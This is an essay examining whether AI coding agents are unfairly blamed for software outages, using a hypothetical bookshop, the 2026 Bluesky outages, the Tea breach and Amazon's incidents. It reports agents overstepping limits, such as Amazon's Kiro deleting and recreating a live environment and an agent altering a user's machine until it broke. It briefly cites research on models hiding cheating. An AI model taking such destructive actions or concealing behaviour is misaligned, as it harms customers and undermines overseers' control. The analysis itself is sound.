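# Whether AI systems are made scapegoats for software failures that humans also cause

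## How fault is assigned when software fails, and what would count as scapegoating

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out software work itself, for example by editing files, running commands or proposing changes. Software companies use these agents alongside human programmers, often on the same code. When that code fails and customers lose data or a service goes down, managers, journalists and users decide how much to blame the AI and how much to blame the people who wrote, checked or supervised the work. Scapegoating means blaming a target more than its part in the failure warrants, so that someone else escapes blame. The target can be an AI system or the person who happens to be working most closely with it.

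### From a change to a failure

Imagine an online bookshop that keeps its customers' shopping baskets in a database. Every night a clean-up job deletes the baskets that nobody has touched for 30 days. The shop wants to adjust that number, so a programmer, Marta, rewrites the job to read it from a settings file. She does not consider what happens if the number is missing from the file. In that case the job treats it as zero and deletes every basket.

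Marta writes the change on her own machine and runs the automated tests, which check that the code does what it should. They pass because her copy of the settings file has the entry. She then opens a pull request, which lets others review the change before it is merged. Her colleague Owen reviews the code and approves it without asking about a missing entry. The change is merged into the main code, and a deployment program copies it to production, the live system that customers use. Nobody has added the entry to the settings file there. The job runs at two in the morning. The monitoring programs watch for crashes and slow pages, and there are neither, so no alarm goes off. Customers discover the loss at breakfast, and the last backup is six days old.

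Marta made one error, and at least six things could have caught it or limited the damage: a test with a blank setting, a question from Owen, a comparison of the two settings files before deployment, a cap on how many baskets the job may delete in one night, a better alarm, and a fresh backup. Safety researchers have a standard model for this, proposed by the psychologist James Reason. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes it as a series of barriers between a hazard and the harm. Each barrier has holes that open and close at random, and harm gets through when the holes line up. In the bookshop, each hole is a contributing factor, one of several conditions that together produced the failure.

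If Marta instead asks a coding agent to make the change, the agent edits the files, runs the tests and opens the pull request. It can make the same mistake she did, though for different reasons. In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) traces human coding errors to causes such as fatigue, limited working memory and project pressure, and a model's errors to the statistical patterns it learned from its training data. He also holds that a person can notice a mistake and reconsider, while a model corrects itself only against a standard that people have supplied. Agents that run tests and repair what fails have narrowed that gap, which he partly grants. But in the bookshop the supplied standard was the test suite, and the tests passed, so an agent would have stopped there, as Marta did.

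*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a more practical way to locate an agent's error, adapted from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It separates system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information it had) and cognitive errors (what it overlooked or misunderstood). For example, the software that connects the model to its tools may have cut a warning out of the test output, the agent may have had no access to the production settings, or it may have seen the warning and misread it. Each possibility points to a different repair, and often to a different person who could have made it. An investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools to tell these possibilities apart, and public incident databases usually lack such sensitive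 material. An outsider who blames the AI is therefore often guessing about why the failure happened, and sometimes about whether the AI wrote the code.

The later barriers also change. Owen may face more pull requests than he can read carefully. In vibe coding, where people build software by accepting AI output with little or no reading of the code, his step disappears. On the blog of PagerDuty, which sells software that alerts engineers when systems fail, Bird (2026) imagines a 2027 outage in which one agent wrote the code, another shipped it, and no human read it because it had passed every test. This is a vendor's scenario, but Bird says parts of it are already true. An agent with permission to run commands on live systems can skip the whole sequence and delete the baskets directly. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among their contextual factors, and cite an agent with remote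 access to a user's machine that altered it until it stopped working.

### Cause, responsibility, blame, accountability, liability

"Whose fault was it?" can mean at least five things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that moral responsibility overlaps with related concepts, and people arguing about AI and software often switch between them.

Something causes a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. Marta's code and the missing entry both caused the loss of the baskets. A cause doesn't need a mind, so a power cut or a coding agent can be one. Responsibility for preventing a failure is a duty that comes with a role, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Owen had this duty as reviewer, although he wrote none of the code, and so did whoever looked after the backups.

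People assign blame after a failure, and they may be wrong. The shop's owner, for example, may blame Marta simply because her name is on the change. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in setting two conditions for deserved blame: a moral agent caused the harm, and did so through a faulty action.

Accountability means having to explain the failure and repair it. Cooper and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that an accountable party owes its explanation to a forum, a body that can question, judge and perhaps punish that party. The head of engineering may owe customers an explanation without having seen the code. Liability is a legal duty to compensate, and under strict liability it can fall on a company that was not at fault. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia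 of Philosophy entry, people often treat liability as the whole of responsibility and so overlook the rest.

When an agent wrote the job, causation is the only sense of fault that clearly applies to it. The shop can assign an agent to check for blank settings, but a person decides that this check is enough. The agent can explain the failure and even write a fix, but the customers' claim is against the shop. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley disputes the common idea that computers escape accountability. He argues that a faulty application is easier to identify and reprogram than a faulty person, and that the corporation behind it is easier to pressure. He has a point, and it fits the distinction drawn here because the pressure he describes falls on a company, which can answer for its product.

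### Blameless review and its critics

After a failure, many software teams write a post-mortem, an account of what happened, why, and what will change. In a blameless review, they look for the conditions that made an error possible and do not punish the person who made it. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering (keeping large online services running), traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal. Reason (2000) had argued in the *British Medical Journal* that focusing on individual error separates unsafe acts from the system in which they occur.

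John Allspaw argued against punishing engineers for software failures in a 2012 post for the online marketplace Etsy, which he republished on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He described a cycle in which punishing one engineer leads others to distrust their managers and withhold details. The managers then know less about how the work is really done, hidden weaknesses remain, and another failure becomes more likely. If Marta expects to lose her job, she has every reason not to mention that she tested only with her own settings file, which the shop needs to know. Google's chapter describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. He reversed it at once, described the incident at a company-wide meeting, and received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause.

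Allspaw argued that this approach does not let engineers off, because they remain responsible for making the system safer. Others want more individual accountability. In medicine, Wachter and Pronovost (2009) argued for a new balance between "no blame" and individual accountability. Their main example was hand-washing. A doctor who does not clean his hands when gel dispensers are everywhere can hardly blame the system. In the software business, Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems* argues that companies depend on post-mortems for everyday accountability, because software post-mortems are far more frequent than those in aviation and the stakes are much lower. It adds that teams that never say whose fault something was miss the chance to learn.

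Much of this criticism is aimed at a simplified version of the idea. Reason wanted a "just culture", in which everyone understands which acts are blameworthy and which are not, and the aviation safety site SKYbrary calls it a mistake to equate that with no blame at all. Telling blameworthy acts from blameless ones is hard, but The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* gives a workable example. An engineer who bypassed three warnings before running a destructive command probably showed poor judgement, unless every example in the manual included the option that switches the warnings off. Repetition also helps locate the fault, which probably lies with the person if one person keeps causing incidents, and with the system if many people make the same mistake.

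An AI tool cannot be afraid for its job, so Allspaw's argument about fear and silence does not apply to it directly. Something similar can happen in training, though. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Baker and others that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. Fear also still affects the people around the tool. Marta has a reason to conceal that an agent wrote the job if her company treats AI use as disgraceful, and a reason to say so and leave it there if the company accepts "the AI did it" as a full explanation.

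The other part of the argument, that blame ends the inquiry too soon, applies equally to a tool. "The model made a mistake" explains as little as "human error". *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes how a team reviewed 22 failures of a live AI agent system that all went on for a time while every automated indicator stayed green. For each failure, the team had to identify a trigger, an amplifier that spread the damage and a concealer that hid it, and explain why these conditions first occurred together when they did. In the bookshop, the trigger was the deployment to a server without the entry, the amplifier was a job with no limit on deletions, and the concealer was monitoring that checked only for crashes. All three would be the same if an agent had written the code.

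A company can restrict or drop a tool without doing it an injustice, which is not always true of a person. A weakness in a widely used model will also recur wherever people use that model. A review can therefore sensibly end by removing the agent's permission to delete things. Reviewers can make that judgement about risk without believing that the agent bears most of the fault.

### The computer as scapegoat, the human as crumple zone

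People blamed computers long before coding agents existed. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. A year later, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm caused by software. She returned to these barriers in a paper with Cooper and colleagues.

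Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. The first is "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to a system that the most visible cause of a mishap is often far removed from the decisions behind it. The second is the habit of treating "bugs" as natural hazards. The third is ownership without liability, where companies claim strong property rights in their software but use licence terms to disclaim liability for the harm it does. The fourth is the computer as scapegoat. Computers now do work that responsible people used to do, so it seems natural to blame them instead, and once people have found one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the human part in it. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which plays a causal role but has no intentions.

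Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes the excuse easier to give. If engineers have shown that a tumour detector is right 94% of the time, they can describe any particular missed tumour as the system performing as expected, even though people chose to accept that error rate. A software company could likewise say that everyone knows coding agents make mistakes. People may use this excuse to dodge blame deliberately, or because they honestly cannot tell whom else to blame. *In Defence of the Human Factor* explains that organisations like to blame security breaches on the employee who made the slip because this is an "acceptable" cause, one that they can correct at tolerable cost, while the underlying problems are expensive to fix. Blaming an AI tool would be at least as convenient, since a manager can switch it off the same afternoon.

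Taken strictly, Nissenbaum's argument is too broad to answer this question. If a computer can never deserve moral blame, then all moral blame of a coding agent is misplaced, regardless of what happened in any particular outage. But someone who says that an agent broke the shop is often making a claim about cause, which can be true.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite error, in which a human with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure. The term compares that person to the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that here the technology is protected. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, concluded that there was too much, and shut off the pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed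 the accident mainly to human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the sequence. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, American news outlets led with the pilots' confusion. They mentioned the iced-over speed sensors further down, though Airbus already knew about that fault and had begun to correct it.

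Elish does not deny that these operators made serious mistakes, but her point is about how the system defines failure. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. That is why she considers a moral crumple zone more than an ordinary scapegoat. The same could happen in software if a company held whoever approves a pull request responsible for it, then had agents produce more pull requests than Owen could read. A commentary on AIhub extends the idea to the time before any failure, when people like Owen quietly catch most of the errors and the AI gets the credit for being reliable.

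The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is a counterexample that Elish also discusses. It gave at least six patients massive overdoses, which were blamed on a "computer mistake" in a newspaper headline. The software was in fact at fault, and the technicians escaped blame. Elish notes that those accidents became public only after months of inquiry, whereas crumple zones tend to form straight after a well-publicised failure. This is a reason to be cautious about anything people say in the first days of an outage, whether they blame software or a person.

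### A test for scapegoating

An AI system is a scapegoat for a particular failure if three things are true:

1. Someone puts fault on the tool.
2. That fault exceeds the tool's causal part in the failure, or exceeds what a human would get for the same act.
3. Someone else gets relief from fault as a result.

The second condition is the hardest to apply, because causes do not divide into shares. Removing either the faulty code or the blank setting would have saved the baskets. Both were necessary, so it makes no sense to say that the agent caused 60% of the loss. One can still say whether the tool had any causal part, and whether the account of the failure leaves out the other necessary conditions. The comparison with a human is often easier. If Marta's slip would have led to a blameless review and a new test, but the agent's identical slip leads only to a statement about "AI error", the agent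 has received more fault for the same act.

The third condition requires that someone actually be relieved of blame, though nobody has to have planned it. Customers who say that AI ruined the shop often mean that the shop was wrong to use it, which puts more blame on the managers. These customers may be mistaken about the facts, but they are not scapegoating anything.

| | People blame the human | People blame the AI |
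|---|---|---|
| **A human acted** | Marta wrote the job and the shop blames her. It has the right author, but the blame is too heavy if it ignores the review, the settings and the backups. | Marta wrote the job and people blame an AI tool that had no part in it. This is scapegoating if Marta or the shop gets off more lightly, and otherwise a factual mistake. |
| **An AI acted** | An agent wrote the job and the shop blames Owen, who approved it. This is fair if he had the time, information and authority to stop it, and a moral crumple zone if he did not. | An agent wrote the job and the shop blames the agent. This is true as a statement of cause, and scapegoating if it hides the people who waved the change through or left the setting blank. |

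Many failures fit both rows because an agent writes the change and a person approves it. In these cases, the row depends on who made the faulty change or ran the destructive command. Approval is a separate human act, and whether the approver deserves blame depends on what they could have seen and stopped.

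## The Bluesky outages of April 2026, blamed on AI-written code

The social network Bluesky went down twice within ten days in April 2026, and both times users blamed "vibe coding". The first outage came from Bluesky's own programming error, though nobody has shown that an AI made it. The second happened because attackers flooded the service with traffic.

On Saturday 4 April, an automatic alert notified Jim Calabro, an engineer at Bluesky, of a problem with the service. He spent most of the weekend looking for the cause while the service kept running with problems, and on Monday 6 April it went down. *Is Bluesky Down?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the outage lasted from about 10:15 a.m. to 12:30 p.m. New York time. *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem* (Calabro, 2026) describes a longer outage, in which the service failed on and off for about half its users over about eight hours. On its status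 page, Bluesky attributed the outage to an "upstream provider issue", meaning a fault at an outside firm it depends on.

Claude, the AI model that many programmers use to write code, was also failing that morning. According to one commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, people took this as evidence that Bluesky somehow ran on Claude, or that vibe coding had brought it down. The timing does not support them, since Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai* (2026) dates Claude's login errors from 11:00 New York time, about 45 minutes after Bluesky's users began reporting problems. AI-written code also does not need the AI to run, so a failure at Anthropic, which makes Claude, could stop Bluesky's programmers from generating new code but would not affect the code already in production.

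### What failed on 6 April

When someone opens the Bluesky app, a program that the engineers call the data plane fetches the posts. It first checks memcached, which keeps frequently used data in fast memory, and goes to the main database only if a post is not there. One of its functions looks up every post in a list, typically 1 to 50 per request. Calabro explains that shortly before the outage, Bluesky had deployed a new internal service that sent fewer than three of these requests a second, but some of them were for 15,000 to 20,000 posts at once.

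This function was missing a single line, so unlike every other function of its kind, it had no limit on how many lookups could run at the same time. A large request therefore started thousands of lookups together, which opened thousands of connections to memcached.

Each connection needs a port, a number that the operating system assigns from a limited range. In *Thoughts on the Bluesky public incident write-up*, on the blog Surfing Complexity, Lorin Hochstein finds that a standard Linux set-up has 28,232 ports available. The data plane kept up to 1,000 idle connections for reuse and closed the rest, but Linux reserves a closed connection's port for about a minute in case stray data arrives late. On Hochstein's figures, a batch of 15,000 lookups reuses 1,000 connections and ties up 14,000 more ports. A second batch within the same minute needs another 14,000, which is more than remain available.

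Without ports, lookups failed, and on Monday those failures led to crashes. The data plane was making a couple of million memcached requests a second, and it wrote a line to its log every time one returned an error. Each write blocked a thread, one of the parallel streams of work inside a program, until the write finished. The program started more threads to compensate, about 1,500 instead of the usual 150, which made it repeatedly run out of memory and crash. Restarting it caused still more errors, because the operating system was still holding the crashed program's ports and the new one could not connect to memcached either. The service would work for half an hour, fail for a while and come back. Calabro does not explain why this began on Monday in particular. Hochstein wonders if the cause was an ordinary rise in traffic.

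Bluesky's engineers broke the cycle that day by having each connection use a random local address, since every address has its own set of ports. They did not find the missing limit until Wednesday, because errors were coming from every part of the system that used memcached and the monitoring did not show which internal service was sending which requests. The missing limit was one of several contributing factors, and it might have done little harm with smaller batches, less logging or better monitoring.

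None of this fits the company's first explanation. Calabro later added a correction and an apology to his post. He had written the status update while looking at network measurements that showed heavy data loss between a cloud provider and Bluesky's data centre. The loss was real but was not the root cause.

### Whether an AI wrote the faulty code

Calabro does not say who wrote the function, when they wrote it, or what the new service was for. He never mentions AI. He singles out only himself, for not noticing that the new service was sending such large batches.

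His silence leaves the accusation unsupported, though it could still be true. A programmer who forgets a line and a coding agent that omits it leave the same code behind, so nobody can identify the author from the mistake. The record of changes that software teams keep would be more useful. If it showed that someone wrote the function before coding agents existed, an agent could not have made the mistake. A recent date would not prove that an agent did, because people still forget lines.

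Calabro also posted his account to Hacker News. In the discussion there, *Bluesky April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem*, commenters argued about connection pools and how the programming language Go handles threads. One pointed out that Blacksky, a separate service built on the same protocol, had stayed up. Blacksky's developers also use AI tools, mainly Claude Code. Its uptime is only weak evidence in AI's favour, since Blacksky is much smaller and did not have Bluesky's new internal service, but anyone who treats Bluesky's outage as evidence against AI-written code ought to consider it too.

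### The attack of mid-April

The second outage began late on the evening of 15 April, California time. Bluesky (2026) attributed it to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which attackers use many machines to overwhelm a service. The attack intensified the next day and interrupted feeds, notifications, threads and search. On 20 April Bluesky reported that the app had been largely stable since the evening of the 16th, despite another attack that afternoon.

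People kept blaming vibe coding after this news. In *Bluesky has been dealing with a DDoS attack for nearly a full day*, another Hacker News discussion, a commenter called minimaxir complained that people had simply adjusted their argument to say that Bluesky might have escaped the attack if it had not vibe coded and its code had been better.

That argument has some basis. Some attacks target the operations that use the most server resources, so inefficient code can make an attacker's job easier, and the first outage had shown how much damage a few huge requests could do. But the accusers didn't know which code the attackers had overloaded or whether a person or AI had written it, and they would have needed to know both to blame AI for this outage. One participant in the discussion claimed that Bluesky had really attacked itself with its own faulty deployment. Another replied that the write-up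 going around was about the earlier outage and did not mention AI.

The company's account also warrants some caution, because an attack is a convenient explanation and Bluesky's first explanation of the previous outage was wrong. However, a group had claimed responsibility for the attack, according to another comment in the discussion.

### Why people suspected AI

About a week before the first outage, Bluesky unveiled Attie, an app that lets people create their own feeds by describing them in ordinary language. The Next Web's *Bluesky's new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) reported that Attie ran on Claude and that Jay Graber had stepped back as chief executive to build it. The announcement was unpopular with Bluesky's users, whom Futurism called a "notoriously anti-AI user base".

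The developers had also spoken openly about using AI to write code, but how much they used it was disputed. One Hacker News commenter said that the company described its code as "99% AI written", while another had heard only that its developers used AI tools, as most developers do. Even the higher figure would not settle who wrote a particular function. It would make AI a reasonable first guess for an investigator to check, but the users who blamed AI did not check it.

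Some of the people blaming AI were joking. One commenter explained that AI's promoters credit it with every small improvement, however weak the evidence, so critics had started blaming it for every small problem. Another replied that Bluesky's team had never credited AI in that way. The joke is fair as satire, but minimaxir complained that people had begun to take it seriously. Promoters' unsupported claims are not evidence that AI caused a particular failure.

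Anderegg (2026), in *Uptime golf*, wrote that many people in his feed blamed both outages on vibe coding, although better explanations were available. He expects uncritical use of AI-written code to cause problems later, but he objects that blaming vibe coding obscures more plausible ways in which AI contributes to outages. At the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, AI agents and the people who use them have added a great deal of traffic, and he thinks its owner, Microsoft, has put AI projects ahead of everything else. Either could make a service less reliable even if people wrote all of its code.

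The accusation against AI at Bluesky meets the first condition for scapegoating, because people blamed the tool. The second is uncertain for 6 April, since nobody outside the company knows whether a tool contributed to the error. For the attack, the blame went well beyond anything the accusers could have known. The third condition isn't met in either case, because the people who blamed vibe coding were blaming Bluesky for doing it. The company got no relief from that, and it never offered AI as an excuse.

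The cloud provider comes closer to being a scapegoat than the AI does. Bluesky blamed the provider, but the provider's network trouble turned out not to be the root cause. Until Calabro corrected the account, Bluesky looked less responsible than it was. He seems to have made an honest mistake.

### The Tea breach and the Claude Code leak

Tea is an app where women discuss men they have dated or might date. It used to ask new members for a selfie or a photo of an identity document to show that they were women. In July 2025 intruders got into a cloud storage system that Tea had left unprotected and took about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 of these verification photos. Digital Watch's *Women-only dating app Tea suffers catastrophic data leak* opened by stating as fact that "unsecured AI-generated code" was responsible, but later attributed the claim to unnamed critics.

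In Tea's case, there was evidence against the accusation. Tea's *Update Regarding Cybersecurity Incident* said that the images dated from before February 2024 and that the company had never moved them to its newer, safer system. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, concluded that vibe coding was not to blame, because AI tools at that time were nowhere near good enough to build such an app. Tea had dated only the images, so Willison was inferring the age of the code, but the inference is sensible. Barracuda's *Vibe coding and the Tea app breach* (2025), a post on the security company's blog, adds that, according to Tea's founder, two developers hired through the freelance marketplace Toptal built the original app.

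The argument from dates covers only part of the breach. 404 Media's *A Second Tea Breach Reveals Users' DMs About Abortions and Cheating* reported that a second flaw had exposed more than a million private messages, some from the previous week. Willison noted this in an update to his post. Tea had at first said that only people who joined before February 2024 were affected, but it then acknowledged that intruders had read some direct messages. An old storage system does not explain how they reached recent ones. Tea did not say who or what had written the messaging code, either in that statement or in its *Notice of a Data Breach*, the letter it prepared for affected users. AI very probably played no part in the first exposure, and nobody has shown that it contributed to the second.

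The vibe coding accusation against Tea was not scapegoating either, because it did not help the company. Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025) discussed it alongside users' negligence claims against Tea.

In the third case the company blamed people. At the end of March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding agent. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that this was "a release packaging issue caused by human error". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave the explanation that ITPro used as its title: "There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated".

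Commentators found this hard to accept from a company so proud of its AI-written code. Tangermann, in *The Fact That Anthropic Has Been Boasting ...*, recalled Cherny's statement earlier that year that AI generated "pretty much 100 percent" of Anthropic's code. But that figure covers writing code, and the leak happened when Anthropic packaged and released it, a process that Cherny said was still partly manual.

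Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation, because it sells the tool that would otherwise be suspected. If an agent had prepared the faulty package, the statement would have shifted blame from the product to an employee. There is no public evidence that an agent did so. Cherny blamed a gap in the process, and his remedy was to automate more of it.

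## Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026, blamed on its engineers

Amazon, like Anthropic after the Claude Code leak, blamed people when its software failed in December 2025 and March 2026, though in Amazon's case there is evidence that AI tools contributed. Employees told the Financial Times that a coding agent had deleted a live system, and Amazon's internal documents listed an AI assistant as a primary contributor to a later outage at its online shop. Amazon sells both tools and was pressing its engineers to use AI every week.

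### The Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power and storage to other companies. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a smaller AWS service that shows customers what they are spending, stopped working in mainland China for 13 hours. Two months later, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported the employees' account in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro had selected a plan to "delete and recreate the environment".

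The plan resembles a common practice in testing. Cloud software can build a whole system from a written template, so engineers often replace a broken test copy instead of repairing it. In production, though, customers can't use the system until the new copy is ready. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes Kiro's action as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, Amazon's program for building systems from such templates.

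Amazon responded within a day in a public post, where it attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and this one allowed more than it should have.

| | What employees told Rosner-Uddin | What Amazon said |
|---|---|---|
| **What failed** | A system that customers use to explore their costs | Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
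| **How long** | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| **What Kiro did** | Deleted and recreated the environment | Nothing either way |
| **What should have stopped it** | A second person's approval, which these engineers did not need | Correct permissions, since the engineer's were "broader than expected" |
| **Why it happened** | Engineers let an agent work without intervention | User error, with AI's involvement a "coincidence" |
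| **Any other AI-related outage** | An earlier one, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer | Not at AWS |

The accounts agree that one service failed in one part of the world, that Kiro was in use, and that the engineer had more access than intended. Nobody claims the damage was great. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", and Amazon received no customer inquiries about this one. GeekWire pointed out that the newspaper's article already included the "user error" defence, so Amazon's correction mostly repeated it more forcefully.

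Amazon and the newspaper differ over the second outage, though by less than Amazon's wording suggests. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error. It then called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. If so, the event was real but the newspaper attributed it to the wrong division.

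TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. The claim still rests on anonymous sources, but they are probably right, because there were four of them and Amazon did not dispute their account in a post it wrote to correct the newspaper's inaccuracies.

### The permission to delete and the decision to delete

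Amazon mainly argues that the same issue could occur with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true if "the same issue" means the faulty role, because anyone using that role could have deleted the environment by hand. People have done worse at AWS without any AI. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) reports that a typo in 2017 disrupted numerous companies that ran their services on AWS.

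Amazon's statement covers the faulty role but not Kiro's choice of repair. If the employees' account is correct, the interruption required both, because a narrower role would have blocked the deletion and a less drastic repair would have left Cost Explorer running.

The comparison with "any developer tool" is weak because an ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody has written the instruction to delete it, whereas an engineer can give an agent a problem and let it choose the method. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, largely agrees with Amazon about responsibility. He says that if he deletes two lines of code and the server crashes, the fault is his and not the text editor's, and that an engineer who sets no limits for an agent is responsible in the same way. He may be right about responsibility, but a text editor doesn't suggest which lines to delete.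 Orosz partly accepts this objection, writing that agents can cause havoc in ways developers don't expect until they have learned the hard way, and that this type of outage had not happened in the past.

A manual action is a fairer comparison, because an engineer who had to fix the same problem would also have to choose a method. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepts that a person could have made the same error but says that no person did, which is correct for this outage. Similarly, the fact that Owen could have written the bookshop's faulty clean-up job doesn't mean that Marta didn't write it.

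The reply does not show that Kiro is more dangerous than an engineer. Showing that would require knowing how often engineers and agents with the same access choose to delete a live system. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. The same uncertainty applies to deletions by other agents, including the one at the software company PocketOS in 2026.

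Amazon could settle much of the argument by saying whether Kiro requested approval for the deletion. According to the company, Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action". If the engineer approved a request to delete the production environment, "user error" is a good description. If the engineer had turned off such requests, or had approved something vaguer, nobody considered the deletion before it happened. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests the second possibility. Even then, the engineer would have made a mistake by leaving the agent unsupervised with that much access.

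It is also unclear who the "user" was. Amazon said that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, but not who had set them. If another team configured the role, the engineer may not have known how much Kiro could do. Readers of the statement will tend to assume that the engineer using Kiro made the error, but someone who never opened Kiro could have made it.

Afterwards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with staff training and other safeguards. Correcting the faulty role would have fixed its permissions, but peer review also lets a second person stop a bad decision that the permissions allow, whether a human or an agent made it. This remedy fits Amazon's claim that the weakness was a general one. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have so much access to production without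 peer review, "AI or not".

Employees had told the Financial Times that a second person's approval was already normal. Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator, with the same permissions, and in this case the operator could act alone. The new rule therefore seems to have ended an exception. Quinn objects that peer review needs people to do it, and that Amazon had been laying them off by the thousands. The objection is reasonable, but nobody has reported how the reviews worked in practice.

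### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's online shop runs separately from AWS's customer services, and in the first week of March 2026 it had its own failures. The two with known losses were these:

- **2 March:** Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. Internal documents named Q, its AI assistant, as a primary contributor.
- **5 March:** Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone made a configuration change outside the approval process. The shop was down for nearly six hours, and customers could not pay, see their account details or check prices.

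Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the second outage, about 52 times the 120,000 it lost in the first. The first outage, the only one of the two with a known AI contribution, accounted for less than 2% of the orders lost in both, so blaming AI for the whole week overlooks most of the damage.

The number of lost orders depends largely on which system failed and for how long, so the ratio does not show that people are 52 times as dangerous as AI, or even more dangerous at all. A small mistake in the checkout system can lead to more lost orders than a serious one in a system that few customers use.

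Calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of changes of each kind, which Amazon has not published. Suppose its engineers made 1,000 changes that week, and one AI-assisted change and one unassisted change failed. If AI had assisted with 900 of the changes, the failure rate would be one in 900 for assisted changes and one in 100 for unassisted ones, so unassisted changes would be nine times as likely to fail. If AI had assisted with only 100, assisted changes would be nine times as likely to fail.

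They would not help much anyway, because there was only one failure on each side. At the usual 95% confidence level, one failure in a week is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 failures a week. The week is also not a fair sample, since people examined it because it had gone badly.

Amazon's public account of the 2 March failure is odd. In its correction, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that the cause of that one was "unrelated to AI". But it also said that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This is evidently the incident in which the internal documents named Q.

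Amazon may have meant that the root cause was the old wiki page, which could also have misled someone who read it directly. That is a good reason to fix the wiki. But a person who opens an old page may notice its date or a reference to a system that no longer exists, and an assistant's summary can leave those clues out. Amazon's statement does not establish whether the engineer would have made the same mistake after reading the page directly.

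Amazon put only part of the blame on the engineer. It said that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have", and that it had updated its internal guidance. An engineer at any company can be wrong about a wiki page, but the loss of 120,000 orders suggests that Amazon had few safeguards to keep the mistake from affecting customers.

### The deleted reference and the disputed sign-off rule

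On 10 March Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the shop's technology, used a weekly meeting to discuss the outages and asked staff to attend, although it was normally optional. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and linked it to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. The note also listed new uses of generative AI, whose safeguards were not yet fully established, as a contributing factor.

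Somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Nobody outside Amazon knows who made the deletion or why. It looks bad, and it might have been an attempt to protect the company's AI tools, but it might also have been an ordinary correction if someone checked the incidents and found that AI had contributed to fewer of them than the first draft implied.

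Amazon's correction contradicts the original note less directly than it seems to. The company was describing a few outages within a week, whereas Roytburg reports that the trend in the note went back to the third quarter of 2025. Both accounts could be true if AI contributed to only one incident in early March and to several in the previous months.

The company's claim that none of the incidents involved "AI-written code" is also narrower than a reader may think. If an engineer asks Q how to do something and then does it by hand, the change is AI-assisted but involves no AI-written code. This seems to be what happened in the 2 March incident. Amazon says that the newspaper corrected some of its first assertions, and the company's statement was a fair reply to anyone who had said that AI-written code caused the outages. But it did not address the wider concern about engineers relying on AI.

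The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about what changed afterwards. According to the newspaper, Treadwell wrote in the briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied this in its correction and to Fortune (2026). Orosz reported the sign-off rule as a fact on 17 March, several days after the denial. Perhaps Treadwell proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or perhaps the newspaper misread the note. The denial is specific and the company would know, so it is safer not to count the rule among the new controls.

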